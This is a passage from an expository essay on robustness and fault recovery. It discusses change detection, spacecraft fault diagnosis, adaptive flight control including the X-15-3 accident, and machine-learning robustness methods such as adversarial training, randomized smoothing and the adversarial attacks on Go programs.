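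A designer can use both a fixed controller and a monitor, and the controller partly determines how long the monitor has to act. With *k* = 1, the cart's error takes 25 steps to grow tenfold at *b* = 2.1 but only 6 at *b* = −0.5. Reducing *k* to 0.5 makes the cart stable at *b* = 2.1, so the monitor doesn't need to act there. At *b* = −0.5, the error then takes 11 steps to grow tenfold instead of 6.

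## How do engineered systems detect faults and adapt to them?

A monitor with only a few steps to act must quickly determine whether a bad reading is noise or the start of a fault. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection and have found a limit on how fast any monitor can react. After an alarm, fault-diagnosis systems identify which part has failed and work around it. Adaptive controllers keep re-estimating the system while it runs, often without identifying the fault.

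### The fastest possible alarm

Suppose that a sensor's readings normally vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that a fault would raise their average to 1. One reading of 1.2 proves little, because a healthy system produces a reading at least that high about once in nine steps. The CUSUM algorithm (short for "cumulative sum") therefore adds up the evidence. After each reading *x*, it updates a running total,

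*S* ← max(0, *S* + *x* − 0.5),

and it raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold. The amount *x* − 0.5 is the logarithm of how much likelier the reading is with the fault than without it. It averages −0.5 in normal operation, so the total keeps falling back to 0. After the fault it averages +0.5, and the total climbs. Because the total can't go below 0, a long healthy period doesn't delay the alarm.

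A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains. In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how good this trade-off can be. He required an average of at least γ steps between false alarms, then measured the average delay in the worst case, for the least favourable moment of change and the least favourable readings before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, gives the reason for using a worst case: no detector has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

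ln γ / *D*,

where *D* is the average information that each reading after the change provides. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the limit to language models that start making things up, describes it as a budget. The detector needs ln γ units of evidence before it stops, and each reading supplies *D* of them.

For normally distributed noise, *D* is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, or 0.5 in this example. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the limit is 9.2 / 0.5, or about 18 steps. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and CUSUM's actual delay is about 15 steps according to a finer approximation.

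| Size of the shift | Average time between false alarms | Approximate shortest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 10,000 steps | 74 steps |
| 1 standard deviation | 10,000 steps | 18 steps |
| 1 standard deviation | 1,000,000 steps | 28 steps |
| 2 standard deviations | 10,000 steps | 5 steps |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only half, while halving the size of the shift quadruples the delay. A designer worried about false alarms, as Anderson and colleagues were in the grid experiment, can therefore remove most of them with a fairly small increase in delay.

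Detection speed also depends on the rule for combining evidence. The simplest monitor in that experiment waited for three failures in a row. In the sensor example, a similar rule would raise an alarm after three successive readings above about 1.67, a threshold that also gives one false alarm per 10,000 steps. It would take 84 steps on average to detect the fault, over five times as long as CUSUM, because a single reading below that threshold restarts the count.

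Beyond that, a monitor can react faster only if it gets more information per step. Four sensors with independent noise would raise *D* from 0.5 to 2 and cut the limit to about 5 steps. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews methods for monitoring many streams of data at once.

CUSUM requires some advance knowledge of the fault. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) notes that George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, but his proof assumes that the behavior of the readings before and after the change is known. If the fault lowered the average to −1 instead of raising it, the total above would stay near 0 and the alarm would almost never sound. A second total could detect downward shifts, but a designer would have to anticipate them and include it. A fault that raised the average by only a quarter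 of a standard deviation would take more than 500 steps to detect.

*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) lets the designer specify a range of possible behaviours before and after the change, which works like an uncertainty set. The detector usually reacts more slowly than one designed for the fault that actually occurs, and the paper gives an upper limit on this extra delay when false alarms are rare. The 2026 paper on bounded means extends the theory to cases where only a class of possible normal behaviours is known. In those cases, *D* depends on the normal behaviour that most resembles the fault. These methods still need assumptions about the readings, but not a list of causes, so they fit Anderson and Perlis's idea of monitoring performance instead of the world.

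### Livingstone on Deep Space One

Engineers who work on fault detection, isolation and recovery design systems that detect a fault, find the component responsible, and restore what that component was supposed to do. An ambitious example is Livingstone, a diagnosis program that flew on NASA's Deep Space One in May 1999. It was part of the Remote Agent, an AI system that planned the spacecraft's activities and carried them out for several days.

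*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how Livingstone works. Its designers model each type of component by listing its possible modes. A power switch, for example, can be on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off or "unknown". They also model how the components connect, but only in rough terms, such as whether a current is flowing. Livingstone tracks every command that the Remote Agent sends and predicts the sensor readings that should follow. If the actual readings differ, it searches for the most likely combination of modes that fits all of them. It then uses the same model to find the most efficient way to restore what the plan needs.

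Suppose the Remote Agent sends a command to turn the camera off, but the switch's position sensor still reads "on". Either the switch or the sensor could be stuck. Assume each component has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If a separate current sensor shows that power is still flowing, a stuck switch explains both readings. If the switch had worked, both sensors would have to be wrong, which has a chance of about one in a million if they fail independently. Livingstone would diagnose a stuck switch and might suggest sending the command again.

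Other repairs include resetting a device and switching to a backup. If no repair works, the Remote Agent abandons its plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state and makes a new plan that does not use the broken part. On Deep Space One, making a plan took 50 to 90 minutes.

A repair can also cause trouble elsewhere. The mechanisms that pointed Deep Space One's engine and its solar panels shared an electronics board. Turning the board off and on could fix a communication fault in the engine mechanism, but the spacecraft would briefly lose control of its solar panels. A recovery program therefore has to check each repair against everything else the spacecraft is doing.

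The team simulated all the faults planned for the flight by feeding the software false sensor readings. In one, the camera's switch appeared stuck on, and the Remote Agent tried several times to turn it off before planning around it. In an earlier simulation, reported by Williams (1996), Livingstone and its companion programs got a spacecraft into orbit around Saturn within a one-hour window despite at least half a dozen failures.

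### Is diagnosis limited to known faults?

Haidarian and colleagues regarded this tradition as limited to faults that engineers already know about, and offered the metacognitive loop's general strategies as the alternative.

The claim is too strong for Livingstone, because its "unknown" mode lets it conclude that a component has failed even when the component's behaviour matches none of its listed modes. Bernard and colleagues say explicitly that this covers failures nobody foresaw. The program can then try a reset or a backup without knowing the cause, much as Haidarian and colleagues would want.

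Livingstone can sometimes work around a fault without identifying the failed component. In another of the simulated faults, a thruster valve was stuck closed. Livingstone used the error in the spacecraft's orientation to narrow the fault down to two valves, but couldn't determine which one was stuck. It recommended a different mode of attitude control that would work in either case.

But Livingstone can only diagnose faults in components that are in its model, and the real fault on Deep Space One came from outside it. On the second morning, the Remote Agent failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule. Telemetry indicated that the software was otherwise healthy. By late afternoon, engineers had found the cause, a programming error that let two of the Remote Agent's processes each wait for the other indefinitely. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues,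 1999) reports that this deadlock had never occurred on the ground, despite thousands of chances.

A metacognitive loop might have detected the problem by checking whether the engine stopped on time, provided that the loop ran separately from the blocked processes. Restarting the software might have freed those processes. Removing the error required changing the code, which even the engineers didn't do in flight. They wrote a patch within hours, but the mission's managers declined to send it because it hadn't been tested enough. The team instead designed a new six-hour test and ran it that Friday with the error still in place, judging that the deadlock was unlikely to recur.

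During that second test, a message about the state of the engine never reached the Remote Agent, so its information about the engine was wrong. The error was harmless, and the experiment met all its formal objectives. Bernard and colleagues say that repeating the sensor messages periodically would have prevented the problem, but they had considered this beyond the experiment's scope.

The planner the Remote Agent relied on for serious failures was brittle too. Its testers had assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. In the months before the flight, the team found that the planner often ran out of time before finding a plan, especially in the unusual situations where a new plan would matter most. They redesigned the flight scenario to avoid the worst cases, and then estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of possible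 starting times.

The argument for the metacognitive loop is therefore right that a diagnosis program depends on its designers' foresight, but wrong to equate that foresight with a list of faults. Livingstone's designers had to anticipate which components could matter and how they were connected. The loop similarly depends on foresight, through its expectations and available repairs.

### Controllers that keep learning the system

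Adaptive controllers often adjust to faults without diagnosing them. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) quotes an early definition of a self-adaptive system as one that changes its parameters through "an internal process of measurement, evaluation, and adjustment". These steps closely resemble the noting, assessing and guiding of a metacognitive loop, but an adaptive controller makes adjustments continually, while a metacognitive loop makes them only after detecting an anomaly.

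In the cart example from the discussion of robust control, a fixed controller stays stable only within a limited range of motor strengths *b*, but an adaptive one can estimate *b* by dividing the cart's last movement by the last command. If the motor reverses, so that *b* becomes −0.5, a controller that starts with an error of 1 sends the command −1, and the cart moves 0.5 the wrong way, to 1.5. Dividing 0.5 by −1 gives the new *b* of −0.5, so the controller next sends the command 3, which brings the cart back to 0.

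Noise makes this much harder. When the cart is close to its target, the controller may send a command of only 0.01. If the wind then pushes the cart back by 0.02, the cart moves by −0.01 and the controller estimates *b* as −1. This estimate wrongly indicates that the motor has reversed, so the next command doubles the error. Practical controllers average their estimates over many steps, which protects them from such mistakes but slows their response to a real fault. They also get the least information about the motor when the system is running smoothly, because their commands are then small.

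By the early 1980s, control theorists could prove that certain adaptive controllers were stable. In 1985 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that these proofs assumed the model had the right structure and only its numbers were unknown, which isn't true of real systems. In their best-known example, the modelled system would be stable at any gain, meaning however strongly the controller responded to errors. The real system also contained a small, fast-acting part that the model left out, which made it unstable once the gain exceeded about 17. A slight persistent disturbance could keep the error from disappearing, and the controller would then keep raising its gain until it passed that limit.

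Something similar can happen to the cart. Suppose its controller starts at *k* = 1, the best setting for a healthy motor, and raises *k* by 0.01 times the square of the error at each step. If wind keeps the error at 0.2 or more, *k* will reach its stability limit of 2 within 2,500 steps. The cart will seem to run well for most of that time and then go out of control, although neither the motor nor the wind has changed.

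Designers now commonly guard against this drift by capping the gain, letting it decay slowly towards a safe value, or pausing adaptation while the error is small. These safeguards require some prior knowledge, such as how large ordinary disturbances can be. Adaptive control reduces what a designer must know in advance, but its guarantees hold only for a stated class of systems.

### The last flight of the X-15-3

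The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. Its control surfaces worked well in dense air but did almost nothing at high altitude, so any fixed controller gain was a compromise between the two conditions. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive system called the MH-96. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it just enough to keep the oscillation small.

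According to NASA's report, the system worked well on most of its 65 flights. It made the aircraft respond nearly the same way at very different speeds and altitudes, without precise aerodynamic data. It even kept working when engineers covered one side of the tail with about half an inch of experimental coating. Pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because backups took over and partly because the gain adjusted itself. This helped them fly the aircraft, but an adaptive controller that hides a fault also removes a warning that something has broken.

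The method depended on interpreting oscillations correctly. Electrical noise or turbulence could resemble the start of instability and cause the system to lower the gain unnecessarily. A large command from the pilot could overload the electronics and mask the oscillation that the system monitored, causing the gain to rise too high. Pitch and roll used the same tail surfaces, so a violent correction in pitch could use up their full range of movement and leave none for roll. Pilots briefly lost control of roll this way on two flights.

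On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 to about 266,000 feet. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The aircraft drops from its carrier plane |
| 10:31:07 | An experiment's motor begins to disturb the electrical system |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports two malfunction lights |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports that he is in a spin |
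| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 drives the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams died in the crash. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the forces produced by the MH-96's oscillations. They say Adams could probably have prevented these by switching the system off when he took manual control, which he apparently forgot to do.

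Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, blame electrical and instrument failures that affected the pilot's decisions, as well as the adaptive system. Adams's main attitude display had two modes, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the other mode. People and instruments detected the anomaly in plenty of time, but nobody assessed it correctly. Ground controllers had clear signs of trouble almost three minutes before the spin, including erratic data and the malfunction lights, but kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. Orr and colleagues think the aircraft could very likely have been saved if the controllers had aborted the mission then.

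In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have coped. They built a computer model of the aircraft and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, went into a spinning dive and developed the same kind of oscillation. With their new controller, it recovered from the same fault and completed the manoeuvre.

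The new controller adapts to lost effectiveness and accounts for how far each control surface can move. When a surface reaches its limit, part of the resulting error comes from the limit, not from a change in the aircraft. The controller calculates that part and excludes it when adapting. This addresses one of the MH-96's main weaknesses, which was that it adapted incorrectly when its controls were overloaded.

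The simulation by Dydek and colleagues is good evidence that the new design can handle one severe fault that defeated the old one, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that a modern controller would have completed all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely. They inferred the sequence of events from the radio transcript and assumed the 80 per cent loss. Their model didn't reproduce the excessive rocking manoeuvre before the spin or Adams's recovery from the spin, and a better controller wouldn't have corrected a misread display. NASA hasn't abandoned the approach. Its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says that the adaptive control designed for the Space Launch System rocket borrows ideas from the X-15.

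### When the repair comes too late

A recovery that is fast enough for one system can be too slow for another. Deep Space One could wait in standby for an hour while its software made a new plan, but Adams's aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillations started.

The cart with the reversed motor shows how a system can run out of time to adapt to a fault. Its error grows by half at each step, and this time the monitor waits for three violated expectations before it flips the sign of *k*.

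| Step | Error | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The motor reverses |
| 1 | 1.5 | First violation |
| 2 | 2.25 | Second violation |
| 3 | 3.375 | Third violation, and the monitor flips the sign |
| 4 | 1.69 | The error halves |
| 5 | 0.84 | The error halves again |

This meets the definition of perturbation tolerance because the monitor diagnoses the fault correctly and performance returns quickly. But if the track ends 3 units from the mark, the cart falls off before the monitor acts.

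Whether the monitor could have acted sooner depends on the noise. With a healthy motor, the expected error after each step is 0, so each reading provides evidence equal to half the square of its error, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the standard deviation is 1, the three readings provide about 1.1, 2.5 and 5.7 units. Their total is just above 9.2, the amount needed under Lorden's limit for one false alarm per 10,000 steps, so as a rough guide, waiting for the third reading is reasonable. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the first two readings already provide 14.6 units, and a monitor that waits for the third acts one step too late to save the cart.

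With the noisier sensor, the designer could accept more false alarms or slow the failure by halving *k* to 0.5. With the lower *k*, the error reaches only 1.95 at the third violation, so the same monitor flips the sign in time. However, a healthy cart also corrects its ordinary errors more slowly.

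## What does machine learning mean by robustness?

Halving *k* made the cart less sensitive to a fault, which gave its monitor more time. Machine-learning researchers also try to make systems less sensitive to change, but they use "robustness" for at least three goals. Adversarial robustness concerns small, hostile changes to single inputs. Distributional robustness concerns changes in the mix of data a model receives. Robust decision-making concerns agents whose actions may not have the effects their designers expected. For each goal, the designer chooses a set of possible changes, much like a control engineer's uncertainty set, and looks for the system that performs best under the worst of them.

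### Small changes to an input

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Let *x* be an input, *y* its correct class, and *L* the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. Adversarial robustness means choosing the classifier's settings θ to

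minimise the average over (*x*, *y*) of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)].

An attacker may add any change δ of size up to ε to each input, and the designer minimises the average, over all inputs, of the worst loss the attacker can cause. The size ‖δ‖ can mean the largest change to any one number in the input, or the Euclidean length of the whole change.

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. For one case the total is 0.15. An attacker changes every input by 0.02, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 0.2, to −0.05, and the answer becomes "no".

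If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel out. Their combined effect would typically be about 0.006 (0.0002 × √1,000), and flipping the answer would take an effect 24 times as large. A designer who tested the classifier with random noise would therefore almost certainly miss the weakness, but an attacker who knew the weights could exploit it immediately.

### Adversarial training

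The usual defence is adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) frames as the worst-case problem above. For each training example, the computer searches for the permitted change that most increases the loss. It then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered example, and repeats. In a neural network, the search may not find the worst change, so adversarial training doesn't prove that the model is safe.

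In the linear example, finding the worst attack requires no search. It lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Training against this attack tends to reduce that sum. If the classifier ignored 900 of its inputs, the same attack could lower the score by only 0.02, but the classifier would also lose any information in those inputs. Using many weakly informative inputs can make a classifier accurate but also easier to attack.

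*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose through adversarial training, using all 186 models on RobustBench, the most widely used leaderboard for such defences. The leaderboard's standard attack combines four methods. The table gives the most robust model in each of three tests that limit how much any one pixel value can change, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Test | Largest change per value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
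|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The last column exaggerates how much accuracy a model loses by being made robust, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. Across all the tests, only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is possible in 2026.

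Before training starts, designers also have to choose the kind and size of input change to defend against. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) warns that an attacker can easily get past the defence with a larger change or a different kind of change. Results from 2021, reproduced in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024), show that the protection could be narrow.

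| Model trained against | No attack | Limited change to each pixel | Limited Euclidean length | Slight warping of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| limited change to each pixel | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| limited Euclidean length | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| slight warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| all three | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% |

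Training against warping gave almost no protection against pixel changes. Training against all three attacks gave some protection from each, but less than training against that attack alone.

The first two rows also show when the defence is worth using. If a fraction *q* of inputs carry the first kind of attack, the ordinary model gets 94.8 × (1 − *q*) per cent right and the defended model gets 86.8 × (1 − *q*) + 49.0*q*. The defended model does better once *q* exceeds 8/57, or about 14 per cent. This treats all errors as equally serious, but a real attacker would presumably target the decisions that matter most.

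### Randomized smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, randomized smoothing can rule out every attack up to a certain size. The program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and counts the classifier's output for each copy as a vote. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only some of the votes.

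*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the best possible bound of this kind. If the winning class has a share *p* of the votes, with *p* above one half, no change of Euclidean length below

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 84 per cent of the votes gives about 1 and 97.7 per cent gives about 2. *R* is called the certified radius.

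For the linear classifier, with σ = 0.25, the noise gives the score a standard deviation of 0.25 × 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.079. The score of 0.15 is 1.9 standard deviations above zero, so 97 per cent of the copies are classified as "yes" and the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.9, or 0.47. The bound is exact here, because a change of 0.015 to every input in the worst direction has a length of 0.47 and brings the score to zero. The earlier attack, which changed every input by 0.02 and succeeded, has a length of 0.63 and is outside the radius.

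The program can only estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the most one can say with 99.9 per cent confidence is that *p* is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the practical maximum at around 4σ.

A larger radius therefore needs more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. In that paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, raising σ from 0.12 to 3.00 increased the average radius for correctly classified images from 0.34 to 1.80, but the model classified fewer images correctly. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1, changing each by 8/255, the limit in the RobustBench test, makes a change of length 1.74. Only the noisiest setting has an average radius close to that length.

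Certified radii can also help attackers. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) uses them to guide attacks on models that divide an image into regions.

### A different mix of data

A model can also fail when no single input is unusual. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Distributional robustness means choosing θ to

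minimise the max over *Q* in 𝒬 of [the average over (*x*, *y*) drawn from *Q* of *L*(θ, *x*, *y*)].

𝒬 is a family of possible data distributions, and the designer minimises the average loss under the worst of them.

For example, suppose a camera system must recognise pedestrians. Model A makes errors on 2 per cent of daytime images and 30 per cent of night images, while model B makes errors on 6 and 10 per cent. Night images make up 5 per cent of the training data. On that mix, A's error rate is 3.4 per cent and B's is 6.2 per cent, so ordinary training favours A. If the family includes every mix of day and night images with up to half taken at night, the worst-case error rate is 16 per cent for A and 8 per cent for B, so B is the robust choice.

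The answer depends on how wide the designer makes the family. If at most one in six images can be a night image, A's worst case is at least as good as B's. A family that contains only mixtures of day and night gives no guarantee about fog.

One can also define the family as every distribution reachable by moving the training data a limited total distance. Although that family is infinite, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, reports that for *N* data points, a worst-case distribution, where one exists, needs at most *N* + 1 points. If instead each data point may move up to ε on its own, this becomes the adversarial problem.

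Roboticists have used the worst-case approach to decide how much weight to give each dataset when they train one model on many. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a method called ReMix that beat equal weights by over 40 per cent and weights chosen by people by over 20 per cent, though it can only rebalance existing data.

### Actions with uncertain effects

A Markov decision process describes a task by its situations, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one situation leads to each of the others. The grid on which Anderson and colleagues tested their learner is an example. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set 𝒫 of possible transition models and looks for the policy π that will

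maximise the min over *P* in 𝒫 of [the expected value of Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ].

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is the discount factor, as in Q-learning. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the framework to two papers from 2005, the year Anderson and Perlis proposed perturbation tolerance.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which the most robust policy has to learn. An agent stands at a fork where one road leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and both lead back to the fork. The agent doesn't know which road is which. If it must follow the same rule on every trip, the best it can do is toss a coin each time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this gets an expected total of 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin only on the first trip, remembers where that road led and takes the good road from then on gets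 4.29, out of a possible 4.74.

This blurs the contrast between robustness and recovery, because the agent does well in the worst case by observing what happens and changing its behaviour. But its designer told it that there were only two possibilities and that the roads would stay as they were, so it never checks again after the first trip. If the good and bad roads later swapped, it would take the bad one every time and do worse than an agent that kept tossing a coin.

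Grand-Clément shows that for general sets, even finding the worst-case reward of one given policy can be NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient method and probably none exists. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is rectangular. In the strict form used in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this means that the effects of each action in each situation may vary independently of all the others.

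That assumption can make a policy far too cautious. At the fork, it would allow both roads to be bad at once, even though the designer knows one is good. The guaranteed reward would then be zero for every policy, so the worst-case calculation would give no reason to choose one over another.

### Training across many simulations

Robot designers often cannot write down a set of transition models, but they can vary a simulator's settings. In domain randomization, they train a model on many simulated versions of a task that vary randomly in lighting, friction, mass or delay. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues hoped that with enough variety, the real world would look to the model like "just another variation". Their detector, trained only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, located real objects to within about 1.5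 centimetres.

*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states the underlying assumption as *P*(φ_real) > 0, where φ_real is the settings that describe the real world and *P* is the distribution from which the simulator draws its settings. Designers rarely know in advance which ranges of settings will work, so they adjust them after trials on the real robot.

Ordinary domain randomization maximises average reward over the simulated versions, so a policy may do badly in a few of them. Some variants train the policy on the hardest versions instead, or against an opponent that pushes the robot off balance. According to He and Xu, this caution helps when conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise sacrifices performance unnecessarily.

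More variety cannot make up for a simulator that leaves out something important. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot for which randomization alone was not enough, so the researchers had to improve the simulated motors first. In a 2018 experiment with cloth, a robot trained in randomized simulation had a success rate of about 90 per cent on the easiest task, but only 40 per cent on diagonal folding and 47 per cent on hanging.

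The best-known demonstration is OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), in which the training software automatically widened the range of simulated conditions as the policy improved. The team tested each policy ten times on a real hand, using a sequence of 43 moves. A policy trained with manually set ranges completed 1.8 moves on average, while one trained for the same amount with automatic ranges completed 3.8. After months of further training at a larger scale, the policy averaged 26.8 moves and completed the full sequence in two of its ten trials.

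The team also repeated an earlier experiment in which the hand turned a block. The policy that had averaged 18.8 successes now averaged 4.0, presumably because the hardware and its setup had changed since. The team had not set out to test robustness to such changes. A policy with very broad automatic ranges averaged 32.0 on the current hardware without being specially tuned for it.

### The attacks on Go programs

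Go programs have long played far better than people, but they can still lack robustness, even though the game's rules are fixed and an opponent can make only legal moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers that won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo, the strongest public Go program, when it was searching deeply enough to be superhuman. Training the attackers took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

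The attackers played poorly and lost to amateurs. The best-known attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo fails to recognise the danger. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against them. For the third, they built a new program around a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. "Visits" measures how much the defender searches before each move.

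| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | long ring, from an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring with a small group inside, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
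| Transformer network | ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack that won 91 per cent of games used only 6 per cent as much computing power as the program it beat, and the one that won 81 per cent used less than 5 per cent. More search helped the program under attack in some cases. At 4,096 visits, the second attack won only 4 per cent of games.

The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. After the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every earlier attacker, but an attacker could still win with a slightly different ring. To a person, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to stop. KataGo seems to have learned to stop particular rings without learning how to stop them in general.

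Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

### Accuracy during a change, or time to recover

These methods resemble robust control more than perturbation tolerance. Their designers specify in advance which changes the system should handle, using a limit on pixel changes, a family of distributions, a set of transition models or a range of simulator settings. Randomized smoothing comes closest to the proofs used in robust control, because its guarantee covers every change within a given radius. Adversarial training and domain randomization are usually supported only by test results.

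The benchmarks also measure how far performance falls, but not how long it stays low. Recovery time means little for a classifier that stops learning once it is deployed, because its accuracy cannot return by itself.

Accuracy is still the right measure for many decisions. A filter that must accept or reject a file gets one attempt, and learning from a mistake afterwards may not undo the damage. An attack may also leave no visible anomaly, because the altered input can look normal and the classifier can be confident in its wrong answer. A monitor that responds only after performance falls would not help with the first such input.

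OpenAI's robot hand is an exception, because the team measured recovery. Its policy had a memory, which let it adjust to the cube and the hand as it worked. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds, and later flips settled at about 4. When the team suddenly changed the simulated physics, flips became slower and failures more common, and then both improved again. After the team disabled a joint, the hand recovered only partly and never did quite as well as one that had worked with a broken joint from the start.

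### Can broad training cover changes nobody listed?

Advocates of broad training can reply that a designer does not need to list every change, because a model that has seen enough variety may learn what matters in a task and ignore the rest. The robot hand offers some support for this. It could still turn the cube under conditions absent from its training, such as when the team put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe. However, the team did not count how often it succeeded under these conditions.

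Image recognition provides stronger evidence, although the first results were ambiguous. In 2019, researchers introduced ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to photographs. Models trained on huge collections of web images now do well on it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that these collections already contain blurry and compressed pictures. A high score may therefore mean only that the training data included the kinds of distortion used in the test.

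Li and colleagues created six distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Most models did much worse on these distortions than on the ones in ImageNet-C, but the best models matched or beat the best people. This is good evidence that broad training can prepare a model for changes outside its training data.

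But models trained this way can still be brittle in unexpected places. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models that answer questions about images, using 133 kinds and degrees of alteration. On their more visual test, most mild alterations lowered a model's accuracy by at most one percentage point, but a mild blur, like the view through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Some resizing and stretching effects lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 severe distortions. These were small models, and stronger systems may do better, but a designer could not have predicted the weak spots from how bad the images looked.

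In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that existing defences against hostile changes gave little protection against new kinds of attack. One later approach trains a model against any change that scores as small on a measure of human perception. According to *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), this protected against several kinds of attack, including recolouring and warping. The designer still has to set a limit on the size of the change, but a single limit covers many changes that nobody listed separately.

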